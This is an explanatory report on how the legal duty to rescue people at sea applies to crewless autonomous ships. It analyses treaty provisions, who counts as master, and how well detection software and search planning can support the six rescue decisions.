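# Human oversight of autonomous ships in life-saving decisions

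## Autonomous ships and how a rescue at sea works

An autonomous ship can do some or all of its work without a person acting at the time. Some have a full crew and a great deal of software. Others sail with nobody on board, steered by software or by people on land. International law obliges a ship's master to help people in distress at sea, but governments wrote that duty with a master and crew on board in mind. How it should work on an empty ship is less settled. Software could make some of the decisions in a rescue and people ashore could make others, but bringing in a person takes time.

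A hypothetical container ship is crossing the Indian Ocean at night with nobody on board, 700 nautical miles from the nearest port. It receives a distress alert from a fishing boat that is taking on water 40 nautical miles to the south, with six people aboard. At 12 knots the ship could arrive in three hours and twenty minutes, and its navigation software can plot the new course in seconds. In an office in another country, an alarm alerts the person monitoring this ship and perhaps two others. The ship's master works in the same building. Meanwhile, a government rescue office is trying to find out which ships are nearby. Who decides whether the ship turns south? If it does, who decides whether a 200-metre ship should come alongside a sinking boat with nobody at the rail to throw a line?

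### Ships, operators and masters

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code for cargo ships in effect from 1 July 2026, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The preamble narrows this wide definition slightly. More automation does not by itself turn a conventional ship into a MASS, and the technology has to augment or replace work that the crew on board would otherwise do. It is still debatable how much the technology must augment that work for a ship to count as a MASS.

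A process on such a ship is autonomous if, under specified conditions, it can determine a "control action" without human intervention. Besides steering, the term covers gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision, so software may find a life raft in a camera image while a person decides what to do about it.

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. A remote operator is a qualified person who does that work. One centre may run several ships.

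The master is the one person responsible for the ship at a given time. On a conventional ship this is the captain, who lives on board for the whole voyage. Under the MASS Code, the master may instead work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several masters may serve in turn on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. If masters ashore worked twelve-hour shifts, a three-week crossing would involve about forty changes of master, and a long rescue could easily span one of them. The master and the remote operator may also be different people, in which case one person controls the ship while another is responsible for what it does.

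Before the Code, the IMO had sorted autonomous ships into four degrees, for a review of how its existing treaties would apply to them.

| Degree | Crew on board | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | The crew, with automated systems and decision support |
| Two | Yes | People in a remote location, with a crew on board who can take over |
| Three | No | People in a remote location |
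| Four | None needed | Software, which takes decisions and acts on them by itself |

"Higher levels of autonomy" means degrees three and four, in which a ship operates with no crew on board and is controlled either by people on shore or by software. The two belong together because in both, the first change for someone in the water is that nobody on the ship can look over the side or lower a net. They differ in who makes the decisions, but a ship may switch between them on the same voyage, with remote control near a port and software control in mid-ocean.

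The Code uses "modes of operation" (autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board), which designers set for each function, instead of the four degrees. Its definitions contain no list of four levels of autonomy, although Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, described the new framework as defining them. The range he gave matches the earlier scale, which is still in use. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reported that shipping declarations may now require a "degree of autonomy", which has caused uncertainty over conventionally operated ships.

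### How a merchant ship carries out a rescue

Some of the stages below overlap or are skipped, depending on the rescue. Ships are meant to carry the third volume of IMO's *IAMSAR Manual* to help crews who have to search, rescue or coordinate other vessels at the scene.

A rescue at sea begins with an alert. People in trouble press the distress button on a radio, set off a satellite beacon or call for help by voice. Sometimes a lookout on a passing ship sees a flare. Inmarsat, a satellite company that carries distress traffic, reports on its *safety hub* data page 741 distress calls in 2025 and 801 in 2024, with 72% of calls from the Indian and Pacific Ocean regions. These figures leave out emergencies that reached rescuers by other routes, and they may include false alarms. An alert typically gives an identity and a position, but it may well not show how many people are in danger or what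 state they are in.

The next stage is contact with the rescue coordination centre, the state-run office that receives distress alerts and directs search and rescue in its region. The ship acknowledges the alert and reports its position, its speed, when it could arrive and what it could do on arrival. Often the centre contacts the ship first. Many centres find ships through Amver, a voluntary reporting system run by the United States Coast Guard, to which merchant ships send their sailing plans. Cyprus Insider's *Cyprus Achieves Fifth Place in Global AMVER Awards for Maritime Rescue Efforts* says the system identifies the nearest participating ship in an emergency and directs it to help. The computer identifies the ship, but a person at the centre normally calls it and the ship's master answers.

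The ship then diverts from its route, which takes extra fuel and time. On the way, the crew of a conventional ship rig ladders and nets over the side, prepare the rescue boat, post extra lookouts and clear a warm space indoors. If nobody is on board to do this, the equipment has to be ready before the voyage starts or work by remote control.

After three hours of wind and current, the people are often no longer at the position given in the alert, and a search is needed. The rescue coordination centre works out a likely area and divides it among the ships and aircraft taking part. Lookouts scan the water and listen for whistles or shouts. At night, a raft with a light is much easier to find than a person's head between waves.

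A large loaded ship takes a long way to stop and steers badly at very low speed. When approaching survivors, masters commonly place the ship upwind of them so that the hull shelters them from wind and sea, then let it drift slowly towards them. But the hull can also crush a raft or roll on top of it.

Recovery, the stage that depends most on manual work, means bringing people from the water or a survival craft onto the ship. Fit survivors may climb a ladder or net several metres up the ship's side. People who have been in cold water often cannot grip a rope, let alone climb, and then someone has to go down to them by rescue boat or on a line and lift them.

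The crew then warm and feed the survivors, treat injuries with medical advice by radio, and find out whether anyone is still missing. This care can last for days. On a ship without crew, the survivors would have to look after each other, with a voice link to shore.

In the last stage, landing, the ship takes the survivors to a port or transfers them to a coastguard vessel that will. Some rescues do not reach the recovery stage. For example, ABS (2026), a ship classification society, reports that Amver ships helped 26 people in 2025 by giving them food, water or fuel.

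### The six decisions

Within that sequence there are six points at which somebody has to choose.

1. To divert: the ship leaves its planned voyage and heads for the people in distress.
2. To decline: the ship carries on, because it cannot help, because going would put others in serious danger, or because closer ships already have the matter in hand.
3. To approach and recover: the ship goes in close and tries to bring people on board. The alternative may be to stand off, keep the survivors in sight and wait for a vessel that can do it more safely.
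4. To choose between casualties: two boats send alerts at once, or some people are in a raft and others in the water, and the ship cannot reach everyone first.
5. To break off: the ship ends a search or a recovery attempt before it has found or lifted everyone, whether because of weather, damage or fading hope.
6. Where to land survivors: the next port on the route, the nearest port, a port that the rescue coordination centre names, or another ship.

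A master usually has to settle the first two within minutes and with little information. A ship that diverts for a false alarm loses some hours and fuel but can turn back, whereas a ship that wrongly carries on keeps getting further away. Suppose the container ship in the Indian Ocean is heading due north when the alert arrives, and an hour passes before anyone turns it round. It then has to cover 52 nautical miles instead of 40, so the one-hour delay makes it reach the fishing boat two hours later. On a ship without crew, if nobody answers the alarm and the software has no instruction to turn, the effect is the same as declining, even though nobody decided to.

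The third decision is harder to reverse, because once the ship is drifting downwind toward a raft, misjudging the wind or swell can kill the people it came to rescue. The fourth and fifth are rare and depend on information that nobody fully has, such as how long an injured person can hold on or whether anyone is left to find. There is usually time to discuss the decision on landing, and one or two governments will want a say in it.

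On a conventional ship, the master makes all six decisions from one bridge, with the same crew reporting what they see. The rescue coordination centre requests and advises, and the owner may telephone, but the master decides. Without a crew on board, these decisions can be divided among different parties. Software might make the turn, a remote operator might handle the approach, and the company's office might negotiate the port. Whether a human needs to decide should therefore be considered separately for each of the six decisions, rather than for the rescue as a whole.

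### Why passing ships matter

Close to land, lifeboats, patrol vessels and helicopters do much of the rescue work. A rescue helicopter has to keep enough fuel to get home, which leaves it little or no time over a casualty far from shore, if it can get there at all. Patrol aircraft fly further and can find a raft or drop supplies, but they cannot pick anyone up. In mid-ocean, the nearest vessel able to lift people from the water is often a passing merchant ship.

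The most recent yearly figures come from Amver, whose ships rescued 164 people in 2025 across 133 reported cases, with 13 ships diverting. Amver also recorded 586 requests that year for a picture of the ships near a given position, so most requests ended without a participating ship picking anyone up. These figures exclude rescues by merchant ships outside the system.

Adding up Amver's ship-by-ship figures gives 113 of the 164 people rescued by seven cruise ships and 51 by six other merchant ships. Of those 51, the *Al Dasma* rescued 40 and the other five ships rescued 11. The MASS Code is for cargo ships, so cruise ships would keep their large crews and doctors, while crewless cargo ships could gradually replace the second group. A single incident can change these totals a lot (Cyprus Insider gives 255 lives saved for 2024), so it would be unwise to infer a trend from two years.

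The number of ships in Amver's system on an average day fell by a quarter between 2015 and 2025, from 7,776 to 5,825. The figures do not explain the fall, which may be due more to ships not signing up than to fewer ships being at sea. But rescue coordination centres already have fewer participating ships to call in mid-ocean than they had ten years ago. If some of the remaining ships could reach people in distress but not lift them aboard, the number of participating ships would overstate the help available.

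### How far autonomous shipping had got by 2026

Few ships operate at the higher levels of autonomy. In May 2026, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number on trial, but gave no count. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) described autonomous ships as "still in their infancy" and distinguished them from autonomous boats, which are smaller and pose less risk. Schuler reported trials of remotely operated and semi-autonomous ships in several regions, particularly on shorter routes between ports. Lifeboats and helicopters are likely to be within reach on short coastal routes, so these trials give little experience of rescues in mid-ocean, where a passing cargo ship may be the only help.

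The usual examples of autonomous ships are the *Zhi Fei* and the *Yara Birkeland*. The Maritime Executive credits the *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. That claim describes the ship's navigation and does not establish whether seafarers were standing by on board. If they were, the voyage was nearer to degree one than to degree four. The *Yara Birkeland*, the "autonomous cargo ship" pictured with Havelock's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships*, carried a crew when it entered commercial service in Norway in 2022. This evidence does not show that a cargo ship can run a regular service with nobody on board, and neither ship's record includes a rescue.

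## The duty to assist and the judgement it asks of the master

For most of history, the law on saving life at sea mainly forbade people on the coast to rob, enslave or kill the shipwrecked. Before radio, a ship out of sight of the coast had almost no way to call for help, so there was little point in obliging other ships to respond. According to *The historical origins of the duty to save life at sea* (2022), a duty to rescue first entered a treaty in 1910, about a decade after the first ships began to carry radio. The 1910 text, quoted in Halog's legal study of ships without crew, *(No) Help in Sight?*, obliged every master to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, "even though an enemy". The duty grew as ships became able to carry it out, so if ships without crew lose some of that ability, either the duty shrinks or the ships have to change.

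### Who owes what

Four treaties set out the present duty.

| Treaty provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982), article 98(1) | The flag state, where the ship is registered | Require its masters to assist anyone in danger of being lost and to go to the rescue of people in distress |
| UNCLOS, article 98(2) | Coastal states | Promote an adequate search and rescue service |
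| International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS, 1974), regulation V/33 | The master | Proceed with all speed on learning from any source that people are in distress |
| SOLAS, regulation V/34-1 | The owner, the charterer, the operating company and everyone else | Leave the master free to take decisions necessary for safety of life |
| Salvage Convention (1989), article 10 | The master, with states enforcing the duty | Assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea |
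| Search and Rescue (SAR) Convention (1979) | States, above all coastal ones | Designate rescue regions, organise services and cooperate with neighbours |

*The International Duty to Assist People in Distress at Sea* (Mandrioli, 2020) argues that all these provisions bind states, even where the wording addresses the master, because treaties create obligations between states. It leaves open the possibility that masters also owe a duty of their own. Either way, national law imposes the duty on them. In the United Kingdom, regulations made in 2020 put chapter V of SOLAS into effect, and *SOLAS V regulations for pleasure vessels*, guidance from the RYA, a British boating association, explains that regulation 33 applies even to yachts.

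*Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue* (Galani, 2025) describes states' duty in rescues as one of due diligence. A flag state must adopt suitable laws and check that its ships follow them, but it does not have to guarantee that every rescue succeeds. The standard of diligence can change over time, so measures that were adequate for a fleet with crews might not be adequate for one without.

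Under the Salvage Convention, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention on Salvage, 1989* (1996), the owner is not liable if the master fails to assist, and people owe no payment to those who save their lives. Both provisions matter more when a ship has no crew. If the law recognised no master for such a ship, article 10 would place the duty to assist on nobody, and the owner, who saves fuel by not stopping, would still not be liable under it.

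The master's discretion comes from regulation 34-1, which IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) added to SOLAS. Under this regulation, nobody, including the owner, may prevent or restrict the master from carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea. Suppose the operating company programs the container ship in the Indian Ocean never to leave its route by more than 30 nautical miles without head office's approval. If the master cannot override the program, the company has arguably restricted the master in breach of the regulation, even if it set the limit months before anyone was in distress. This problem does not arise if the master can override the limit.

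The master's discretion has limits. A rescue service, or the master of the ship in distress, may requisition ships that have answered the alert, after consulting their masters as far as possible. The masters of the requisitioned ships must then continue at full speed towards the people in distress. Regulation 34-1 protects only decisions necessary for safety, so a master who sails on to keep to a schedule cannot rely on it.

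### What the qualifying words leave to judgement

Under UNCLOS, a master has to assist only as far as possible without "serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers". To judge that, the master considers how the ship handles in the swell, how much water is under it, and whether its cargo could catch fire beside a burning boat. Some of this can be written as rules, such as a minimum distance from open flame for a petrol tanker, and software can keep a ship out of water that is too shallow for it. "Serious" is harder to put into numbers, because a risk of damaging the hull might be worth running for six lives but not for an empty raft, and the master may not know yet which is out there.

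When a ship has no crew, the master has less to weigh against the duty to assist. Coito (2021), an officer of the United States Coast Guard, expects in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that crewless ships will spare rescuers some of the seas and weather that now force them to suspend operations. However, the exception to the duty still covers the ship as well as the people on it, so on the wording alone a master ashore could refuse to risk an empty vessel. That refusal would be hard to defend if only the ship and its containers were at risk, and easier if the ship were a tanker that might spill oil on a coast. Once survivors are aboard, the master has to consider their safety too.

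UNCLOS also requires the master to proceed to a rescue only so far as this "may reasonably be expected" of them. Halog's test is what an ordinary seaman would judge reasonable in the situation. In his example, a ship several days away need not make the detour when a number of others are much closer, but might have to if it were the only ship available.

Software can compare arrival times faster than a tired officer can. If a second ship is 25 nautical miles from the sinking fishing boat and makes 10 knots, it would arrive in two and a half hours, fifty minutes before the container ship. A rule that sends whichever ship gets there first would let the container ship continue its voyage. But if the second ship has no means of lifting people aboard, or its master has not answered, the six people on the fishing boat still need the container ship to come.

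Mandrioli finds no commercial ground among the exceptions to the duty to assist, and an English court held as early as 1880 that the law should not penalise someone who is late under a contract because they went to help. Software that weighs the cost of the delay when deciding whether to divert would therefore apply a test that the law does not allow a master to use.

Regulation 33 of SOLAS excuses a master from going to assist if the ship is unable to proceed, or if the special circumstances of the case make it unreasonable or unnecessary to do so. "Unnecessary" comes closest to a rule, because the regulation lists events that release a master. A master is released on learning that the rescue service has requisitioned other ships but not the master's own, and that those ships are complying, or on hearing from the people in distress, the rescue service or a ship that has reached them that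 they no longer need help. Software can watch for such messages, although someone has to be fairly sure they are genuine. "Unreasonable" is much harder to program, because special circumstances are mostly ones that nobody thought to list in advance.

A master who does not go to assist must enter the reason in the log and should inform the rescue service. Software could write and time-stamp the entry. But an operator's failure to answer is not one of the three grounds for not going, so a ship that carries on for that reason has no lawful reason to record. The entry also identifies a person whom investigators can question, which is one argument for keeping a named human in charge.

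Read literally, the provision says that the ship "considers" a diversion unreasonable and the master logs why. The drafters almost certainly did not mean that a ship could make this judgement itself, so it would be unwise to use the wording to argue that software may make it.

### An overcrowded boat and a suspected trap

Suppose the container ship finds a wooden boat with 150 people on deck instead of a fishing boat with six. The boat is low in the water and its engine has stopped. The duty is the same, since SOLAS applies regardless of people's nationality or status or the circumstances in which a ship finds them. If the ship comes alongside, people may rush to the near side and capsize the boat, but the boat may also sink if the ship stays away.

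None of the exceptions quite fits. UNCLOS excuses a master because of danger to the rescuing ship and those on it, but here the danger is to the people in distress. A master who holds back may still be helping, however. Mandrioli points out that assistance can range from passing on information to taking people aboard, and that the master has to work out the most that can be done in the circumstances. A ship that waits upwind, shelters the boat from the waves and gets lifejackets across to it is assisting, and may save more lives than one that goes straight in.

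To choose, the master has to estimate how long the boat will float, whether the people on it will stay seated if asked, and when a smaller vessel could arrive. For the early part of the response, a standing instruction could require the ship to stop at a set distance from a crowded boat, request smaller craft at once, and approach only at the lowest speed that allows steering. The instruction would need an exception for when the boat starts to sink, because keeping the set distance would then leave people to drown. Somebody has to recognise that moment, perhaps from a camera picture at night, and order the ship in. The number of people also makes it harder to care for them after the rescue. Coito expects crewless ships to have little capacity for shelter or medical care, particularly when many people need rescue at once.

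A boat can capsize even when the rescuing ship approaches it carefully. Galani describes *Safi v Greece*, a case about a migrant boat that sank near a Greek island, killing 11 people. The European Court of Human Rights held that it should assess the Greek authorities' operational choices in light of the difficulties they faced, including the number of people crossing. The case concerned a state's rescue service and does not govern merchant ships, but it would be reasonable to judge a master in the same way, by what he or she could know and do at the time.

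In the second hard case, the distress call may be a trap. *The historical origins of the duty to save life at sea* describes people on the coast after the fall of Rome who drew ships in by pretending there was a port, then plundered them. Regulation 35 of SOLAS prohibits using a distress signal except to indicate distress, which makes such a lure unlawful but does not help the master recognise one. Regulation 33 has no exception for suspicion alone, so a master who stays away has to rely on serious danger, or on special circumstances that make it unreasonable to go, and then log that reason.

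A master who suspects that a distress call is a trap might consider recent attacks in the area, whether the caller can answer simple questions, whether the rescue coordination centre can trace the beacon's owner, and whether the boat is behaving like one in trouble. Suppose the master then thinks there is a one in four chance of a trap. With a crew of twenty, going in would risk twenty people's safety for a three in four chance that six others really are sinking, and sensible masters might disagree about whether to go. If the ship has no crew to take hostage, the suspicion is a much weaker excuse for not going. The ship could at least stop a mile away and send pictures to the rescue coordination centre. Attackers could still do a great deal of harm if they seized a loaded tanker.

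Attackers can learn a fixed rule, which is a weakness here but not with the crowded boat. If crewless ships always divert to a beacon, anyone with a beacon can choose where they stop. If they ignore every call from waters with a history of piracy, the fishermen who work there lose their nearest help. Some steps could safely be automatic, such as calling the rescue coordination centre and looking for a second source. The decision to sail the last mile to the caller is probably better left to a person, whose choices can also be harder to predict.

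### Whether the duty survives without a master on board

One view is that the duty lapses on a crewless ship, because the treaties place it on a master and the ship has none. Coito, who examines the dispute by degree of autonomy, quotes the maritime lawyer Eric Van Hooydonk, who says a shore-based controller's task is "not entirely similar" to a master's. Van Hooydonk argues that treating the two as equivalent is reasoning by analogy, which is generally discouraged in international law. The argument looks stronger for a ship run entirely by software, since nobody is obviously in command.

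Mandrioli has a good answer. None of the provisions requires the master to be on board, and the master is whoever commands the ship, wherever that person is. The international convention on seafarers' training likewise defines the master as "the person having command of a ship", without mentioning place. If someone ashore already meets the definition, no analogy is needed. Van Hooydonk is right that the jobs differ, and a controller watching several ships through cameras will know less about each than a captain on the bridge. That is a reason to worry about how well the person ashore can carry out the duty, but it does not show that the duty no longer applies.

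On this second view, the duty passes to the remote operator on shore. Coito cites Natalie Klein, who suggests that the operator could be the "functional equivalent" of the master, and Paul Pritchett, who reasons that the operator chooses the speed and course and can decide whether to stop and help. Coito agrees, mainly because the duty exists to save lives and already applies to commercial, recreational and military vessels. He also finds some support in the international collision regulations, which define a vessel "not under command" as one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. A remotely operated ship can manoeuvre, so perhaps it is under its operator's command. This argument is weak, because a ship may be able to manoeuvre even when it is unclear who is responsible for it.

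Pritchett's reasoning also supports placing the duty on whoever has the controls, who may not be the master. The more natural reading is that the duty falls on the master, who must then be able to order the operator to turn the ship.

The master is hardest to identify when software controls the ship in mid-ocean. Craig Allen, another scholar of the law of the sea, has raised the possibility that the programmers could be the master, and others have suggested that the ship might be its own master. Coito commits himself to neither, and expects that a duty may develop as the technology matures. Neither idea fits regulation 33 well. The programmers receive no distress alert and may have left the company years before, while a ship cannot explain its reasons to a court or suffer a penalty. It is simpler to insist that a person is responsible at every moment, even when software is steering, and the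 MASS Code's definition of the master supports this approach.

*Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships* (Tsimplis, 2023) suggests changing the duty for a ship without a master, possibly by placing it on the owner or the controller. This would address the gap in the Salvage Convention and put the duty on the party that pays for rescue equipment. However, states would have to agree on a new rule, and a duty on a company does not ensure that anyone is awake and able to act when an alert arrives at night.

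A ship with a clearly identified master might still be able to do very little when it arrives, so a third group of arguments concerns the flag state. Halog argues that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare. Conventional ships stock food and medical supplies, maintain rescue gear and train their crews, and SOLAS already requires all ships to have plans for recovering people from the water. If ships could sail with no preparation at all, the duty would have no effect, and states must interpret treaties in good faith. He concludes that a flag state fails to exercise due diligence unless it requires its crewless ships to be capable of rescue.

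Mandrioli reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. The treaties are flexible so that a master can respond to a particular emergency. A state that registers ships unable to take anyone aboard does not serve that purpose, because it limits in advance what masters can do in every emergency.

The best reply is that article 98 obliges states to impose a duty on masters and sets no standard for building ships. Conventional ships already vary a great deal. A loaded tanker with a low deck is easier to climb onto than a car carrier with sheer sides, yet it would be strange to say that a state breaks the treaty by registering car carriers. Due diligence also leaves states some choice of means. This reply is persuasive against a demand that every crewless ship match a crewed one, but less so against Halog, since the car carrier at least has ladders, a rescue boat and people to use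 them.

Mandrioli proposes making recovery equipment compulsory, while Halog derives that requirement from existing law. The law does seem to require some preparation already, but it is harder to tell from the wording how much.

### Whether relaying the alert and standing by is enough

Most of the disagreement in practice is about content. Mandrioli reports a survey by the Comité Maritime International, a body that brings together national associations of maritime lawyers. Most of those who answered thought that the duty could apply to a ship without crew. They parted ways over what it would then require:

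- The British position, which Mandrioli takes from an industry code of practice, was that a ship's technical capabilities define the duty. The master would have to make "best endeavours" to inform the search and rescue authorities. The German and American answers were similar.
- The Maltese answer went further and accepted the lack of crew as an excuse for not providing assistance.
- The French answer was that crewless ships should sail only if they can recover people and protect them on board, with cabins and food.

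Mandrioli treats these answers as the views of states, but they came through lawyers' associations, so they are probably better evidence of informed opinion than of government policy. Separately, Finland told the IMO that a crewless ship might have to take part in a rescue in ways other than lifting people from the water.

Relaying an alert can save lives when a ship picks up a faint voice call or sees a flare that nobody else has noticed. It would do almost nothing for the fishing boat in the Indian Ocean, because the rescue coordination centre already has the alert and is looking for a ship to send.

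The wording of SOLAS also counts against the narrow reading. Regulation 33 requires the master to proceed, with an exception for a ship that is unable to do so. A crewless ship with a working engine can proceed, even if it cannot lift anyone from the water when it arrives. The regulation's opening words limit the duty to ships "in a position to be able to provide assistance", so a ship with nothing to offer might fall outside it, but few ships would have nothing to offer. Coito suggests that a crewless ship could drop a life raft or supply water, food and basic medical stores to keep people alive until crewed rescuers arrive. It could also search with thermal cameras, perhaps with a drone. He warns that wind and current may stop the ship from holding its position, and bad weather is often the reason people need rescuing.

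A crewless ship that can help in any of these ways should normally go. It is less certain whether it must also be able to take people on board. Halog thinks it must, because he reads "proceeding to the rescue" as including getting people onto the ship, feeding and treating them, and carrying them to a place of safety. He thinks a crewless ship could do most of this with boarding equipment that survivors operate themselves and an emergency room with food, water and medical supplies, but could not provide hands-on care by trained people. He finds support in the January 2026 draft of the MASS Code, though a voluntary code cannot by itself settle what a treaty requires. Tsimplis likewise thinks the duty aims to make the ship available as a refuge for stranded people.

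Those who take the British view can point to SOLAS, which requires masters to treat people they have taken aboard with humanity, "within the capabilities and limitations of the ship". Under this wording, the duty is limited by what the ship can do as built. Mandrioli objects that a crewless ship's limitations result from decisions to save money, and that money is no excuse for failing to help. This goes a little too far. The law does not let the master weigh money when making the decision at sea, but every ship is designed to a budget, and no one expects a container ship to carry a surgeon and a helicopter. Halog himself describes a balance between cost-effective design and the ability to assist, although he does not accept commercial reasons alone. A ladder that survivors can reach and a heated room with drinking water would cost little compared with a 200-metre ship.

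The choice of standard could decide which of the six people on the fishing boat survive. If the container ship can only drop a raft and stand by, they would have to wait 35 hours for a patrol vessel coming 700 nautical miles at 20 knots. Fit people in a dry raft might well last that long, but someone with a serious injury might not, and would also be least able to climb a ladder.

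## What automated systems can do in a rescue

Whether the container ship could do more for the fishing boat than drop a raft depends on what its software and equipment can do at each stage of the rescue. Automated systems already handle digital alerts well. They can often find people in the water, though with many false alarms. There is almost no evidence yet that they can lift anyone onto a large ship.

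### Receiving the call

Ships' radios decode digital distress alerts automatically, so software on the container ship could pass the caller's position and the ship's arrival time to the master within seconds. Some alerts also give the type of emergency, such as fire or flooding. The software could not determine from the message alone whether the alert was genuine, because people press the distress button by mistake and beacons fall overboard.

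Voice calls are harder for software to handle. Speech recognition can turn a call into text, but good results on clear speech do not show how well it would transcribe a frightened person shouting over an engine on a weak radio signal. If the software gets the latitude wrong by one degree, the fishing boat's plotted position will be off by 60 nautical miles, which is five hours' sailing at 12 knots. The officer on a conventional ship would ask the caller to repeat the position, then ask how many people are aboard and whether they have life jackets. Software could ask the same questions, but for now it would be sensible to play the recording to a person on shore as well.

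### Finding people in the water

Most camera systems find a person in stages. The software marks patches of the picture that may not be water, picks out those that look like a person, tracks them from frame to frame, and raises an alarm if its confidence score stays above a set threshold. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer people but raises more false alarms.

*Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) shows how much a detection system has to filter out, even when its target is a vessel, which is far easier to see than a person's head in the water. The software modelled what the sea normally looked like and marked anything that differed, which could include waves, glints, foam and camera noise. A second program then classified each marked patch by its appearance and rejected 11,634 of 26,316, or 44%. The system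 also relied on a fixed map of which parts of the picture were sea, which would not work on a ship rolling in a swell because the whole picture moves.

Many newer detectors use a single neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to scan the whole image at once. *Enhancing life jacket detection for maritime search and rescue using YOLO models* applies YOLO, a popular family of these networks, to detecting life jackets, which are larger and brighter than a wet head. A person in the water without a life jacket is harder for the software to detect and has less time to be rescued.

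Distance also makes a person in the water harder to detect. Suppose the container ship has a camera whose image is 3,840 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view. At 337 metres, each pixel covers about 10 centimetres of sea, so a head is two or three pixels across. At one kilometre, a head is smaller than a pixel. Zooming in makes the head larger, but the image then covers less of the sea.

Thermal cameras work in the dark because they detect differences in temperature. A warm head stands out well against cold water, but less well in the tropics, where the sea can be nearly 30°C and wet hair soon cools to about the same temperature. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause false and missed detections in infrared images at sea. The review recommends combining infrared with ordinary cameras, so that each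 makes up for some of the other's weaknesses in poor light and rough water.

Radar has a longer range than either kind of camera, but it can only detect objects that reflect its signal. In 2024 a pleasure boat on Lake Erie collided with an uncrewed research boat nearly five metres long that showed only about a foot of hull above the water. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, thought radars on pleasure boats in the area were unlikely to detect the research boat. A large ship has better radar, but a swimmer's head is a much smaller target, and the waves around it also return echoes.

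The best published figures are for ZOE, a man-overboard camera system from the Scottish company Zelim. The technology magazine New Atlas reports that ZOE detected 97% of cases in a 90-day trial, with one false alarm a day. Based on this result, Lloyd's Register certified it in April 2026 to the international standard ISO 21195, which requires at least 95% detection and no more than one false alarm a day, according to Maritime Magazines' *Safety @ Sea*.

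ISO 21195 covers people falling from the ship that carries the cameras. The cameras can watch a known strip beside the hull, and a falling body moves in a distinctive way. A ship with nobody on board needs instead to find people from elsewhere, who may have been in the water for hours and may hardly be moving.

An earlier figure for ZOE is closer to that task. WorkBoat, a trade magazine, reported in 2024 that the system detected people already in the water with 96.8% accuracy from 337 metres. Andy Telling of Zelim, who sells the product, says coastguards assume a 20% chance of detection on each search pass. But the two figures measure different things, since a search pass can fail because the person was never within 337 metres or was behind a wave when the ship went by. A detection rate also holds only for the sea and light conditions in which it was measured, so it would be unwise to expect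 96.8% at night in a gale.

Drones can see over the waves, but they have to fly fast to search a large area, and speed blurs their images. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) tests a camera whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, which reduces blur. The researchers added artificial blur to existing footage of people in the water and examined how the camera's benefit varied with exposure time and how many false detections it produced. False detections are a particular worry with this kind of sensor because waves constantly change in brightness. The study is useful for comparing cameras, but it cannot replace a test flight at night over a rough sea.

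### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the container ship runs such a system all year and passes within range of a person in the water, with no prior alert, once in ten years. At one false alarm a day, the crew would get about 3,650 false alarms for each such encounter. The true rate of encounters is probably lower, since Amver's 13 diversions in 2025 come to one for roughly every 450 ships in the system on an average day.

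At one false alarm a day, the system would raise 3,650 false alarms in ten years. If there were one real case in that time and the system detected 97% of real cases, it would raise 0.97 real alarms on average. Only about one alarm in 3,800 would be for a real person, even though the system met the standard every day.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a thermal camera checks whatever set off the first alarm, and it rejects 95% of false alarms and confirms 90% of real ones. This leaves 183 false alarms in ten years, but lowers the chance of detecting the real person from 97% to 87%.

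The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be real during a search. Suppose there is an even chance that someone is in the area, and the ship brings all of it within the detector's range in six hours. On average, the detector would raise one false alarm every four searches and a real one in nearly half of them.

| Situation | False alarms | Real detections | Share of alarms that are real |
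|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of ordinary sailing | 3,650 | 0.97 | 1 in 3,800 |
| The same, with a second check | 183 | 0.87 | 1 in 210 |
| Six-hour search after an alert | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2 in 3 |

An alarm from the same camera therefore deserves a different response depending on whether the ship is already searching for someone. In ordinary sailing, a ship that turned back for every alarm would lose half an hour each time and more than a week a year. Software could instead slow the ship, zoom in and send a few seconds of video ashore before anyone considers a turn. During a search, the ship should probably treat every alarm as a person until there is evidence otherwise. The table slightly overstates how reliable alarms are during a search, because searches often take place in rough water, where a detector is likely to raise more false alarms than usual.

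### Planning the search

To plan a search, software estimates where the person could have drifted. A common method is to simulate thousands of people at the last known position, move each one with the current and wind plus some random variation, and see where they gather. The result is a map of probabilities, which the software uses to choose a route.

*Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident* (2026) describes a system that uses drones to search for people who have fallen overboard. It estimates the search area from weather measurements taken on the ship. One of its route-planning methods kept a high success rate whether the drone's detector was good or poor, but this method needs more computing power as the search area grows. Large field tests with coastguards or maritime organisations are still to come.

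Accurate weather data matters because errors in wind and current data add up over time. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard stationed six uncrewed sailing boats on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026 to measure wind, waves and water temperature for rescue crews. People on shore piloted them around the clock. The boats were meant to help crews prepare, not to lift people from the water.

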